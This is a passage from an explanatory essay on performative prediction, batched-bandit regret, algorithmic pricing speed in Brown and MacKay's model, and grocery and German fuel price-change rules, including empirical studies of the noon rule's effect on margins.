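Stability is also a limited goal, because a stable model only has to fit the data it produces. For example, a bank can correctly forecast a high default rate that its own interest rates caused. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable models are close to the best ones when ε is small compared with γ. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest loss of any model once its effect on people is counted. In the example used for the proof, this happens when ε is between half the limit and the limit, where retraining reliably converges. If the feedback is moderately strong,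 a speed limit that helps a loop settle may therefore lead it to a model with high loss.

### When the feedback is too strong for retraining

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues constructed a case of reinforcing feedback in which gradual updates diverge at any step size. With β and γ equal to 1, the multiplier in their proof is the same as in the bank example, with ε in place of *s*. Anagnostides and colleagues then asked whether a better procedure could always find a stable model. They proved that once εβ/γ rises even slightly above 1, finding one is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game with several players, for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. In the worst case, any procedure, including any update schedule, needs a number of retrainings that grows exponentially, although particular loops may be much easier.

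Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, found a way to stabilize one common kind of feedback loop. If part of the outcome does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video whose watch time a platform predicts, the operator can add a penalty for large predictions during training. This divides the feedback by 1 plus the penalty's weight. With *s* = 1.5 and a weight of 1, the multiplier falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and retraining converges. The penalty works like a soft cumulative cap, because it pulls every version of the model towards the same reference point.

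The resulting predictions are proportional to quality but have the wrong scale. They are good enough to rank videos, but a bank that needs the actual chance of default would have to correct the scale first. Anagnostides and colleagues are more sceptical of such penalties in general, since a strong penalty can remove the stable models worth finding.

Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three consecutive versions. With full steps and no penalty, *s* is the second change divided by the first. The bank's forecasts rose from 12% to 13% and then to 14.5%, changes of 1 point and 1.5 points, so *s* = 1.5. For the bridge, the changes were −12.5 and +18.75 minutes, so *s* = −1.5. An operator could use this calculation to check whether smaller steps would help before adopting a limit. It doesn't work if outside conditions change between versions.

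Another remedy is to retrain on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest. Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that this makes the forecasts settle in examples like the school's. There, the forecasts would run 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43%, approaching 50%. Each new result counts for less than the one before, so the steps shrink automatically.

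If people may react in any way, Farina and Perdomo's guarantee also requires the operator to keep every past version and pick one at random for each case. Two pupils with identical records could then get different forecasts, which is the kind of arbitrary difference that makes churn objectionable.

The number of releases needed for such a mixture used to be a serious obstacle. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method needs a number of releases proportional to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. For a model with five parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 23 releases, ignoring constants and smaller factors, compared with about 10,000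 under the general guarantee for earlier methods. They also prove that no method can do much better at high precision. Because the number of releases grows with the number of parameters, the result offers little practical help for a neural network with millions of them.

### What few updates cost in learning

Limiting updates also slows learning from experience. The usual measure of this slowdown is regret, the total loss from the choices made minus the total loss from using the best fixed choice from the start. If a shop shows some visitors the worse of two checkout pages and loses 500 sales as a result, its regret is 500 sales. In the first of the two papers by Farina and Perdomo, a mixture of past versions is also closer to stable when the regret per release is smaller.

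Computer scientists call the shop's problem a bandit problem, after the one-armed bandits in casinos. The shop learns only about the page it shows, so it has to try both. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) examines what happens when the decision maker can act on results only between a few rounds. Clinical trials motivated the work, since doctors treat patients in two, three or four phases and analyse the results after each. With *M* rounds and *T* decisions, worst-case regret grows roughly as

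$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

The table gives the values for a million visitors, ignoring constants, and the points at which the shop should update.

| Rounds | Regret | Update after this many visitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | never |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | about 2,700 | 2,700 and 139,000 |
| 4 | about 1,600 | 1,600, then 63,000, then 398,000 |
| No limit | 1,000 | every visitor |

The two-round case shows where the formula comes from. The shop tests both pages on the first *n* visitors, then commits to the better one. If one page is much worse, the shop loses up to about *n* sales during the test. If the pages are nearly equal, the test may pick the wrong one, because a comparison based on *n* visitors is accurate only to about 1/√*n*. An error of that size over *T* visitors loses about *T*/√*n* sales. For a million visitors, the two losses are equal at *n* = 10,000, where the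 test is accurate to one percentage point and a one-point mistake loses 10,000 sales.

A few updates thus recover nearly all of the benefit of constant updating. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the result to any number of options. The number of rounds needed to match the best worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic factors, grows very slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of *T*. When the options differ by a clear margin, faster learning is possible, but matching it takes more rounds, on the order of log *T*. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), regret in that case with *M* rounds is at most about *T* to the power 1/*M* times the unrestricted rate. For a million decisions, this factor is 10 with six rounds and 2.7 with fourteen.

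The timing of the updates matters as much as their number. The good schedules in the table put the first update very early and the later ones far apart. If a rule required four equal rounds, the shop would serve 250,000 visitors before learning anything, and its worst-case regret would be of that order, more than 150 times as high as under the good four-round schedule. *The Impact of Batch Learning in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a related problem, where updating in batches multiplies regret by the batch size. An operator who may time four updates a year freely can therefore keep worst-case regret much lower than an operator limited to one update a quarter.

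### A price on every change

A regulator or operator could also penalize each change instead of limiting the number of changes. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) studies this approach in an adversarial setting, where losses may follow any pattern, including the worst one for the learner. With a fixed penalty per switch, regret over *T* decisions, including the penalties, grows roughly as *T* to the power 2/3, which is 10,000 for a million decisions. Without the penalty, it grows as the square root of *T*, or 1,000.

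*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains the higher rate. The learner must switch between options to find out which is better, and each switch costs money. In the hard cases, the losses of both options drift up and down together. If page A sells well on Monday and page B sells badly on Thursday, the difference may be due to the day. Only results from just before and just after a switch are comparable, so the shop has to keep switching, about 10,000 times in a million visits, to detect a small difference.

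Even with a penalty for switching, regret stays near the square root of *T* if the learner can see how every option would have done, including those it did not choose. Software can sometimes approximate this feedback by running a new version silently alongside the old one and scoring both. This suits a fraud model, at least for payments that went through, because the bank later learns which of them were fraudulent. Silent testing works less well in a feedback loop like the bridge forecast, because drivers cannot react to a forecast they never see.

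Gan's *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* settled the exact rate in November 2026. It is lower than the 2/3 power by a factor of (log *T*)^(2/3), which is about 6 for a million decisions. The usual method divided time into equal blocks and kept to one option throughout each block. Gan proved that this is not optimal. The better method switches up to four times at random moments within a block and gives more weight to observations close to a switch. Here too, making changes only at fixed times misses information that freely timed changes would provide.

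### A world that changes by itself

Four rounds are enough for the shop only under the bandit model's assumption that each page's average success never changes. That assumption is reasonable for a drug's effect on the body, but poor for fuel prices or the news. In the four-round schedule, the last update comes after 398,000 visitors. If customers' tastes change just afterwards and the rejected page now sells 5 percentage points better, the shop shows the wrong page to 600,000 people and loses 30,000 sales.

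Regret, as usually defined, understates this loss because it compares the shop's results with those of the best fixed page. The page that is better now was worse for the first 400,000 visitors. If the gap was also 5 points then, the measured regret is only about 10,000. Regret can therefore be low even when a slow update schedule does damage in a changing market.

The guarantees for few rounds also no longer hold if the losses can follow any pattern. A shop that divides a million visitors into *M* equal blocks, and treats each block as one decision, can guarantee a regret of about *T*/√*M*. With four blocks this is 500,000, compared with 1,600 in the unchanging world. Reducing it to 10,000 takes 10,000 blocks. Few real markets are as bad as this worst case, so the regret from limiting updates will usually fall between the figures for the unchanging world and the worst case.

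*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies a setting in which part of the data responds to the deployed model and the rest changes for unrelated reasons. The unrelated part weakens the feedback. If half of the data do not depend on the model, a multiplier of 1.5 falls to 0.75 and full retraining converges. But the stable model now moves, and the bound on the operator's total extra loss grows with the distance it moves. Retraining on the latest data works well if that movement is slow and badly if it is fast and erratic.

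In the bridge example, a limit on updates adds to this loss. Suppose roadworks push the balance point up by one minute a day, and drivers respond with *s* = −1.5 as before. If the app updates daily with the best step size, *h* = 0.4, its forecast stays one minute behind. With *h* = 0.1, which is just as stable, the forecast settles four minutes behind. If the app keeps *h* = 0.4 but updates only every fourth day, the forecast is one minute behind on the first day of each four-day cycle and four minutes behind on the last.

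## How the speed of price updates affects competition

One online shop may change its prices every hour and another only once a week. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, showed that the faster shop's speed can raise prices at both shops without any agreement between them, even though that shop can undercut any rival within the hour.

### A fast seller and a slow one

Suppose two websites sell the same allergy tablets. Some customers prefer one site and some the other, so a small price difference moves only part of the trade. Each site's weekly sales follow this demand curve, with prices in dollars:

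$$\text{packs sold} = 100 - 10 \cdot \text{own price} + 10 \cdot \text{rival's price}$$

This is Brown and MacKay's own example with larger numbers. To keep the sums simple, the tablets cost the sites nothing.

If both sites set their prices at the same moment once a week, both charge $10, sell 100 packs and earn $1,000. Neither would earn more by changing its price alone, because at $12 it would sell 80 packs and earn $960, and at $8 it would sell 120 packs and also earn $960.

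Now one site starts repricing hourly, while the other still reprices every Sunday. The hourly seller can see the weekly seller's price and choose the most profitable response, which is halfway between $10 and that price.

The weekly seller sets its price knowing that the hourly seller will respond. If it charges $15, the hourly seller settles at $12.50, and the weekly seller sells 75 packs and earns $1,125. Cutting its price to $12 would bring in $1,260 a week only if the rival stayed at $12.50. The rival would drop to $11 within an hour, and the weekly seller would then earn $1,080. Since a cut brings no lasting gain, the weekly seller stays near $15, and the hourly seller stays just below it and earns about $1,560. Each site does what is best for itself, so an antitrust authority would find no collusion.

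The size of the effect depends on α, the share of the week's customers who arrive after the fast seller has had a chance to respond:

$$\text{weekly seller's price} = \frac{30}{3-\alpha}$$

If customers arrive evenly through the week, α is 1/2 for a rival that reprices twice a week, 6/7 for daily repricing and 167/168 for hourly repricing.

| Fast seller reprices | Weekly seller's price | Fast seller's price | Weekly seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
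|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week, at the same time | $10.00 | $10.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Twice a week | $12.00 | $11.00 | $1,080 | $1,210 |
| Daily | $14.00 | $12.00 | $1,120 | $1,440 |
| Hourly | $14.96 | $12.48 | $1,125 | $1,557 |

Most of the price increase comes from the first few extra updates. Limiting the seller that updates hourly to one change a day would lower one price by only 96 cents and the other by only 48 cents. Both prices return to $10 only if the sellers update equally often and at the same times.

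In this equilibrium, the hourly seller never uses its extra updates, because the weekly seller's price stays the same all week. The hourly seller's ability to respond is enough to keep prices up, so an inspector who counted price changes would see no difference between the two sites. A limit of one change a week would achieve nothing if each site could choose when to make it, because the hourly seller would make its change an hour after the weekly seller.

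Competition alone is unlikely to close the gap in speed. If both sites repriced twice a week, each would earn $1,000 again, so one of them could raise its profit 8% by going back to weekly updates. Brown and MacKay conclude that sellers who can choose their speed will choose different speeds.

### Formulas that follow a rival's price

Equal speed brings prices back to $10 only if the sites choose their prices afresh at each update. Pricing software usually applies a fixed formula many times before anyone revises it. Suppose both sites use this one:

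$$\text{own price} = 10 + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \text{rival's price}$$

Both sites then charge $15, the price a single owner of both would choose, and each earns $1,500. If one site cuts its price to $12, the other's formula lowers its price to $14, and the first site earns $1,440. Neither site therefore has a reason to cut its price, even though both update prices equally fast. The formula contains no threat of a price war, and an outsider without detailed knowledge of demand could not tell it from an ordinary competitive response.

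The theory is less definite here, because these formulas can hold prices at almost any level, including below $10. Brown and MacKay expect high prices partly because of a simulation in which firms tried formulas at random and kept the ones that raised their profits. Most ended up with prices above the competitive level.

Formulas based on rivals' prices can also produce a runaway feedback loop like the one in the bank's default forecasts. Brown and MacKay mention two booksellers on Amazon who priced the same book this way. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round raised both prices by 27%, and the book reached nearly $24 million. A book starting at $100 would take about 52 rounds to reach that price.

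### Prices at five American retailers

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. Their data run from April 2018 to October 2019 and contain about 3.6 million prices. They refer to the retailers only by letter.

| Retailer | When it changed prices | Price compared with A, same products | Simulated effect of speed differences on price | Simulated effect on profit |
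|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | | +4.5% | +22.0% |
| B | At any hour | +6.6% | +10.1% | +6.4% |
| C | Daily, 3 to 6 a.m. | +9.6% | +5.1% | +11.1% |
| D | Weekly, early on Sunday | +28% | +1.9% | +4.5% |
| E | Weekly, early on Sunday | +33% | +1.7% | +3.8% |

To test whether the fast retailers reacted to the slow ones, the researchers compared weeks when D changed a product's price with weeks when it didn't. In the 72 hours after a change at D, retailer A made 0.77 more changes than usual to the same product's price, an increase of 13%. Retailer B made 0.32 more, an increase of 34%. This timing suggests that A and B were responding to D. If all three had been reacting to the same news, the fast retailers would probably have changed their prices first.

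But the reaction took two to three days, and the model's largest effects require a response within hours. In the worked example, a three-day delay would reduce the weekly seller's price from $14.96 to $12.35 and its rival's from $12.48 to $11.18.

Slower retailers charged more, as the model predicts, but the gaps in the table exist mostly because more of D's and E's customers consider no other online retailer. Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to the five retailers' prices and market shares, using Google searches as a stand-in for the shares. They then simulated what each retailer would charge if all five set prices simultaneously. D and E would still charge 32% and 36% more than A.

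In the simulation, differences in speed raise average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%, and reduce consumer surplus (the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay) by 4%. These estimates assume that all five retailers have the same costs, and that each faster retailer responds before its slower rivals have sold much. The second assumption fits the data poorly, because A and B took days to respond and the researchers found no sign that C responded to D or E at all. The true effect on prices may therefore be smaller than 5.2%.

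### The proposal to regulate pricing frequency

In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), MacKay and Weinstein base a proposal for regulation on this model. They look for a remedy outside antitrust law because antitrust enforcement against collusion depends on finding an agreement, but in the model a single firm can raise a whole market's prices by installing better software.

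MacKay and Weinstein consider two kinds of rule, neither of which would set prices directly. One would limit how often firms may change their prices, and the other would forbid pricing algorithms from relying on rivals' prices. As precedents, they cite regulations from the early twentieth century, when new ways of displaying and discounting prices disrupted markets. They also discuss price controls.

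In the two-site example, a frequency limit would restore the $10 price if it put both sites on the same schedule. But the sites could still keep formulas such as "10 plus a third of the rival's price" in place between updates. A ban on using rivals' prices would remove those formulas, although a seller might still detect a rival's price cut from a drop in its own sales. The ban would also stop shops from automatically matching a competitor's lower price, a practice many shoppers would be sorry to lose.

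### The benefits of fast repricing

Fast repricing is most useful when goods are about to lose their value. A supermarket with 30 bowls of salad that expire at midnight can sell more of them by cutting the price at five o'clock. If the store uses paper labels, someone has to print and replace them, so small price cuts are often not worth the trouble.

*The Effects of Menu Costs on Retail Performance* (2021), a study by Stamatopoulos, Bassamboo and Moreno, examined an international grocery retailer that installed electronic shelf labels in 2015. These are small screens that staff can update remotely. The retailer then made more and smaller price changes. It sold more goods at a lower average price per unit, and its gross margin still rose by far more than the savings on labour. Most of the gain came from products with a short shelf life. Shoppers and the retailer both benefited, and selling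 more short-lived food probably also reduced waste.

The argument for raising prices in a shortage depends on how fast supply can respond. A higher fare can bring out more ride-hailing drivers within minutes. A higher price for bottled water during a storm cannot bring in more bottles before the next delivery, though it may stop the first customers from clearing the shelf. The remaining bottles then go to the people most willing to pay, who may be the richest. A limit of one price rise a day would therefore do much more harm in ride-hailing than in a supermarket that restocks every morning.

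### What happened after shops installed electronic labels

Many American lawmakers worry that electronic shelf labels will bring surge pricing to supermarkets, such as higher ice cream prices on hot afternoons. Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Sanders and Robert Bray tested this in a study published in late May 2025, as Newsday reported. They analysed more than 180 million product observations from before and after a grocery chain installed the labels, according to UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels*. Coupons in the News' *Nothing to Fear Here* (2025) identifies the chain as Schnucks, based in St. Louis.

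The researchers counted a price rise as a surge if it lasted no more than seven days and was followed by a price cut. Stamatopoulos told Packaging Insights that they excluded rises that marked the end of a promotion. Surges affected 0.005% of products a day before the labels, and the share was 0.0006 percentage points higher afterwards, according to TechSpot's *New study finds little evidence of surge pricing*. In a shop with 40,000 products, that would be a rise from 2 surges a day to about 2.2. The share of prices that changed on a given day also stayed at about 4.5%.

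This is good evidence that electronic labels do not lead to surge pricing by themselves. But it comes from one chain, which could have used the labels differently, and the retailer in the 2021 study did change its prices more often. In McCombs School of Business' *Digital Shelf Labels*, Stamatopoulos also gives a practical reason for the lack of surges. Shops find it hard to measure how customers respond to prices, so pricing for a passing event such as a hot afternoon would be technically difficult. Better pricing software could make this easier.

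The study also does not test Brown and MacKay's theory, in which a seller that updates prices quickly can keep them high for months without a surge.

### State laws on grocery prices

Debates about grocery prices often merge three complaints. One is that prices change too fast, as when eggs cost $4 in the morning and $5 in the evening. Another is that prices are personalized, as when an app charges one customer $5 and her neighbour $4 at the same moment. The third is that prices are too high, as when eggs cost everyone $5 all year. A cap on how often prices can change would prevent the evening increase, but it would still allow personalized prices and high prices.

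When Maryland Governor Wes Moore signed a grocery pricing law in April 2026, his office combined speed, price increases and surveillance data in one description. It said the law targeted practices driven by "the ability to instantly spike prices based on surveillance data" (Customer Experience Dive, 2026). The original bill, the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 895*, did address the speed of price changes, defining dynamic pricing as varying prices "within a business day" based on demand or other factors.

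Legislators then replaced that definition. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), the final law covers only "a personalized price" based on a consumer's personal data. It applies to delivery services and to food shops of at least 15,000 square feet. These shops may still change their prices several times a day, according to Modern Retail's *What Maryland’s dynamic pricing ban says about the electronic shelf label debate* (2026).

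The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) bans grocery prices based on personal data. One exception lets a shop charge customers different prices if serving them costs different amounts, provided that "a price shall not be changed more than once in a 24-hour period". This daily limit applies only under that exception, so a shop that charges everyone the same price and uses no personal data may change that price as often as it likes.

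The act also pauses new use of electronic shelf labels for a year while a state agency studies them. The pause begins on February 1, 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act Prohibiting Surveillance Pricing for Groceries* (2026). Shops that already have the labels may keep and repair them.

Vermont's law comes closest to a limit on speed. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to miscellaneous agricultural subjects* (2026) prohibits shops from using electronic labels or real-time dynamic pricing to raise prices "when a retail establishment is open to the public". Shops may still correct "genuine and documented pricing errors" on the labels while open, but must tell the customers present.

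| State | Limit on fast prices | Limit on personalized prices | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | None | No higher food prices based on personal data | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| New Jersey | One change in 24 hours, only for prices that reflect differences in the cost of serving customers | No grocery prices based on personal data, with exceptions | Takes effect on August 1, 2027 |
| Vermont | No rises by electronic label or real-time pricing during opening hours | None | In force since July 1, 2026 |

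A Vermont shop that closes overnight can still raise its prices by any amount while it is closed, but a shop that never closes can use electronic labels to raise prices only to correct an error.

The rule probably places little burden on most shops. The retail trade body NRF says that staff typically send out price changes outside shopping hours anyway. The rule also doesn't affect evening markdowns. An earlier Vermont bill, H.371 of 2025, would have required at least 24 hours between any two changes to a price, so a shop that cut the price of salad at five o'clock could not have restored it for the next morning's fresh stock.

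In Brown and MacKay's model, the slow seller keeps its price high because it expects a fast rival to answer any cut with another cut. A cap on price rises alone, such as Vermont's or Germany's rule of one fuel price rise a day, still lets the rival cut its price at any time, so the slow seller has the same reason to keep its price high.

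## Germany's rule of one fuel price rise a day

A petrol station that changes its prices more than 20 times a day almost certainly uses software to set them. Software that tracks nearby stations and adjusts prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the software's introduction to test whether it raises prices.

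No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the economists inferred it from sudden breaks in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Stations that expect to gain most may also be the first to buy, so the economists used adoption across a whole brand to predict adoption at a single station.

Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both used the software. An early version of the paper, from 2020, put the rise at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for pairs that both used the software. Margins in those pairs took about a year to start rising, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. The evidence is indirect because the economists never observed the software itself, and they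 may have misclassified some stations.

### Price cycles before the rule

German fuel prices move in Edgeworth cycles, in which a sharp rise is followed by a series of small cuts. Suppose two stations face each other across a road, and a litre costs each of them 1.70 euros including tax. One charges 1.80, the other charges 1.79 to win its customers, the first cuts to 1.78, and so on. Near 1.71, another cut would gain almost nothing, so one station jumps back to 1.80 and accepts losing customers for a few minutes until the other follows.

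In 2013, Germany began requiring stations to report price changes almost immediately to a public database, which supplies the comparison apps and can also be read by competitors. According to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, the number of price cycles grew over time from one a day to seven or eight, so a full cycle took about three hours. Benzinpreis.de counted 31.7 cents of daily price rises at the average station, or roughly 4 cents per cycle. In late 2025, 13% of stations changed their prices more than 30 times a day, according to the Bundestag bill.

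### What the law allows

The idea of a limit predates the war that prompted the law. In November 2025, the Bundesrat (2025), the chamber that represents the federal states, passed a resolution on transparent fuel prices and supported examining Austria's limit of one rise a day. The final law, *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), took effect on April 1, 2026.

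Stations may raise their prices only at noon but may cut them at any time, and the law does not limit the size of either change. The law also applies to oil companies that dictate prices to the stations. A deliberate or negligent breach can bring a fine of up to 100,000 euros. The economics ministry must report on the results after one year.

The law differs from the bill in two ways. The bill covered only diesel and the standard petrol grades E5 and E10, because those are the only prices stations must report to the database. The law covers all petrol and diesel, including premium grades that are harder to monitor. It also requires the Bundesrat's consent, not just the Bundestag's, before the government can suspend the rule by decree.

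The bill's drafters left price cuts unrestricted to preserve competition. They also expected the whole package, which gave the cartel office new powers over wholesale prices, to hold down fuel prices.

### Why the rule encourages a large rise at noon

A station that sets its noon price too high can cut it within minutes, but one that sets it too low has to wait until noon the next day to raise it. Suppose a station sells 300 litres an hour and learns at one o'clock whether the right price for the 24 hours from noon is 1.80 or 1.90 euros a litre.

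If the station opens at 1.80 and 1.90 was right, it gives up 10 cents on every litre until the next noon, a total of 720 euros. If it opens at 1.90 and 1.80 was right, it loses some customers for an hour and then cuts its price, which might cost it 15 euros. Opening at 1.90 is therefore better unless 1.80 is at least about 98% likely to be right. The example leaves out the extra customers that a low price attracts, but including them would not remove the imbalance.

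The rule also makes price cuts harder to undo. Before the rule, a station that cut its price at two in the afternoon could raise it again by five. Now it must wait until noon the next day, while rivals can still match the cut within minutes. The station gains a little extra trade and then earns less on every litre for up to 22 hours. A cut made closer to noon costs the station less because it can raise its price sooner. Stations therefore have reason to set a high price at noon, lower it slowly and compete hardest in the late morning.

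The average price could still rise or fall. If drivers learn to wait for the cheap hours, stations have to compete harder during them. But Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, shows in theory that a rule like Germany's can raise the expected average price.

### The effect on margins

*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, by economists at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf and the research institute ZEW, was the first empirical test. They used prices from about 15,000 stations for the 14 days on either side of April 1. For each station and day, they calculated a margin by taking the pump price without taxes and fees and subtracting the wholesale price at the ports of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp, averaged over three days. They then looked for a break on April 1:

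$$\text{margin} = \text{station} + \text{weekday} + \text{holidays} + \beta_1 \cdot \text{after} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{day} + \beta_3 \cdot (\text{after} \times \text{day})$$

"Station" is each station's usual margin, and "after" is 0 before April 1 and 1 from that day on. The coefficient β₁ measures the jump, β₂ measures a gradual trend, and β₃ measures any change in that trend.

The estimated jump in the margin on petrol was 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre, depending on the controls. The effect peaked at about 8 cents in the first week, around Easter, and then settled just below 6 cents. Since the margin excludes value-added tax at 19%, a 6-cent rise in it adds about 7 cents a litre to the pump price, or 3.50 euros to the price of filling a 50-litre tank.

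| Stations | Rise in petrol margin, cents per litre |
|---|---|
| All | 5.7 |
| Brands with fewer than 50 stations | 6.7 |
| Brands with 50 to 399 stations | 6.4 |
| Brands with 400 or more stations | 5.9 |
| Western Germany | 5.1 |
| Northern Germany | 5.7 |
| Eastern Germany | 6.0 |
| Southern Germany | 6.4 |

The rise was less than a cent larger at small brands. The economists suggest that big chains held back because regulators watch them more closely. Their introduction describes the effect in eastern Germany as weaker or absent, which contradicts their estimates.

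For diesel, the estimated effect was 2.3 cents and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that diesel margins stayed the same, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.6 to 7.3 cents and so includes an effect as large as the one for petrol. Diesel margins had already swung widely in the two weeks before the rule, while petrol margins had stayed within about 2 cents of their level the day before it took effect.

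The study's main weakness is that it has no control group, because the rule began at every German station on the same day. The petrol estimate uses more than 420,000 observations, but they cover only 29 days and a single change of rules. Anything else that raised petrol margins at the start of April would look like an effect of the rule. The war affecting oil markets was then in its fifth week, and the cartel office's new powers took effect on the same day as the rule. Petrol margins had been steady beforehand, which makes a coincidence less likely but cannot exclude one.

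The federal government's *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), its answer to questions from the Left Party in May, describes the same weeks differently. According to it, the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on April 1, fell, peaked again on April 8 and then dropped to roughly its late-March level. That drop apparently occurred within the study's window, but the economists still found an effect on petrol of nearly 6 cents.

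The two accounts may use different wholesale prices. The economists used prices at the North Sea ports, while the government did not name its data series or give figures in cents. The government reported that the gap between crude oil and wholesale petrol prices widened in early April and stayed wide. If wholesale prices inside Germany rose more than those at the ports, refineries and wholesalers may have received part of the 6 cents. The noon rule would then be a less obvious cause, because it applies only at the pump.

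The economics ministry also objected that the study tracks posted prices and ignores how much fuel drivers buy at each hour, according to The Peninsula's *German petrol price control law has backfired* (2026). If many drivers moved their purchases to the cheap hours, the average price they paid rose by less than the average posted price. This criticism is fair, but it does not show that drivers paid less than before. Prices also dipped several times a day under the old cycles, and some drivers bought fuel then.

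Small brands had the largest estimated rise in margins, but just over two thirds of independent stations surveyed by their trade association wanted the rule abolished, according to dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026). The extra margin may have faded by the time of the survey, or the trouble of complying may have outweighed it.

### Fewer changes and wider swings

The rule reduced the average number of price changes from between 20 and 22 a day to 6 or 7, according to the German federal government. One of these is the noon rise and the rest are cuts. Prices now peak once a day instead of seven or eight times. They are lowest between about 7 a.m. and noon and highest between noon and 4 p.m.

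The size of the daily swing moved the other way. In June, ADAC compared the highest and lowest prices of an average day at more than 14,000 stations, as Newswav reported:

| Fuel | Gap under the rule | Previous record | Saving on 50 litres at the cheapest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super E10 petrol | 14.6 cents | 12.5 cents (May 2025) | 7.30 euros |
| Diesel | 18.4 cents | 16.7 cents (May 2022) | 9.20 euros |

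ADAC suspected that oil companies had added a risk premium to the noon price, which fits the incentive to start high. Prices still swung much less than some had feared. Before the rule began, benzinpreis.de's *Neue 12-Uhr-Spritpreis-Regel dreht Preisbenachteiligung um* (2026) predicted a daily range of more than 28 cents and a single noon jump of 31.5 cents, almost the same as the sum of all the day's rises under the old system. But stations have less reason to cut prices now that they can no longer reverse a cut, so they have less to recover at noon.

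In July, the Bundeskartellamt's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), a quarterly report on fuel prices, credited the rule with far fewer price fluctuations. This is consistent with ADAC's record swings, because prices can move further in one direction while moving less in total. Under the old cycles, the average station's price moved about 61 cents a day, counting both rises and cuts. If the noon rise is now about as large as ADAC's petrol gap and the cuts reverse it by the next morning, the daily total is about 29 cents.

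How this affects drivers depends on when they can fill up. A driver who passes a station at 11:30 every morning can easily save money, but one who runs low at one o'clock on a long motorway trip pays the day's highest price, and waiting an hour or two no longer helps much. The website benzinpreis.de predicted that business customers would gain and commuters would lose, presumably because many commuters are at work during the cheap hours.

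*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* estimates that the rule's effect on petrol margins was about 5 cents lower at 7 a.m. than at midnight, and about 4 cents higher at noon than at midnight. These comparisons do not show that morning prices fell below their old level. If the midnight effect was close to the daily average of 6 cents, petrol became slightly more expensive even in the early morning.

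### How many stations broke the rule

The German government reported in May that under 3% of price changes in the first month broke the rule. Well over 90% of those violations fell between 11:30 and 12:30, which the government attributed at least partly to technical problems with the new system. A second count of violations, also published in May, seems to conflict with the government's.

The consumer service Mehr-Tanken found that 2,995 of 15,240 stations, or nearly one in five, raised prices at a forbidden time, according to dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026). It counted about 17,000 such rises between April 1 and May 11, excluding any between 11:30 and 12:30. The share of stations that broke the rule ranged from 8.2% in Berlin to 25.6% in Bavaria.

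The counts are consistent when expressed as shares of all price changes. If 15,000 stations report 6 or 7 changes a day for each of three fuels, the database receives about 12 million changes in 41 days. Mehr-Tanken's 17,000 rises are about 0.14% of these. Under the official figures, up to 0.3% (a tenth of 3%) could fall outside the hour around noon.

A count of stations looks worse because a single forbidden rise puts a station on the list. If every station had a 0.5% chance of a forbidden rise each day, about 19% of them would have had at least one after 41 days. The stations on Mehr-Tanken's list averaged fewer than six forbidden rises each. If all three fuels went up together each time, those rises could have happened on as few as two occasions in almost six weeks.

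The operators denied breaking the rule on purpose. Daniel Kaddik, head of the association of independent stations, said a new price has to pass through the checkout system, payment terminals, price board and pumps before it reaches the cartel office. A slow connection or a customer still refuelling can delay the report. Such delays could explain a rise recorded at 12:10 but are unlikely to explain one recorded at five in the afternoon. In August, many companies still reported deviations and problems in applying the rule, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026).

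The cartel office collects the suspicious reports and passes them to the states, which can impose fines or issue warnings instead. The bill's explanatory notes exempt unforeseeable transmission delays caused by technical faults. When the Left Party asked how many breaches and fines there had been, the federal government gave only the share of deviations and said the states were responsible.

### Austria and Western Australia

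Two older rules differ from Germany's in ways that affect how stations compete.

| Place | Price rises | Price cuts | Prices that the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, since 2026 | Once a day, at noon | At any time | All stations |
| Austria, since 2011 | Once a day, at noon | At any time | The cheaper half of stations |
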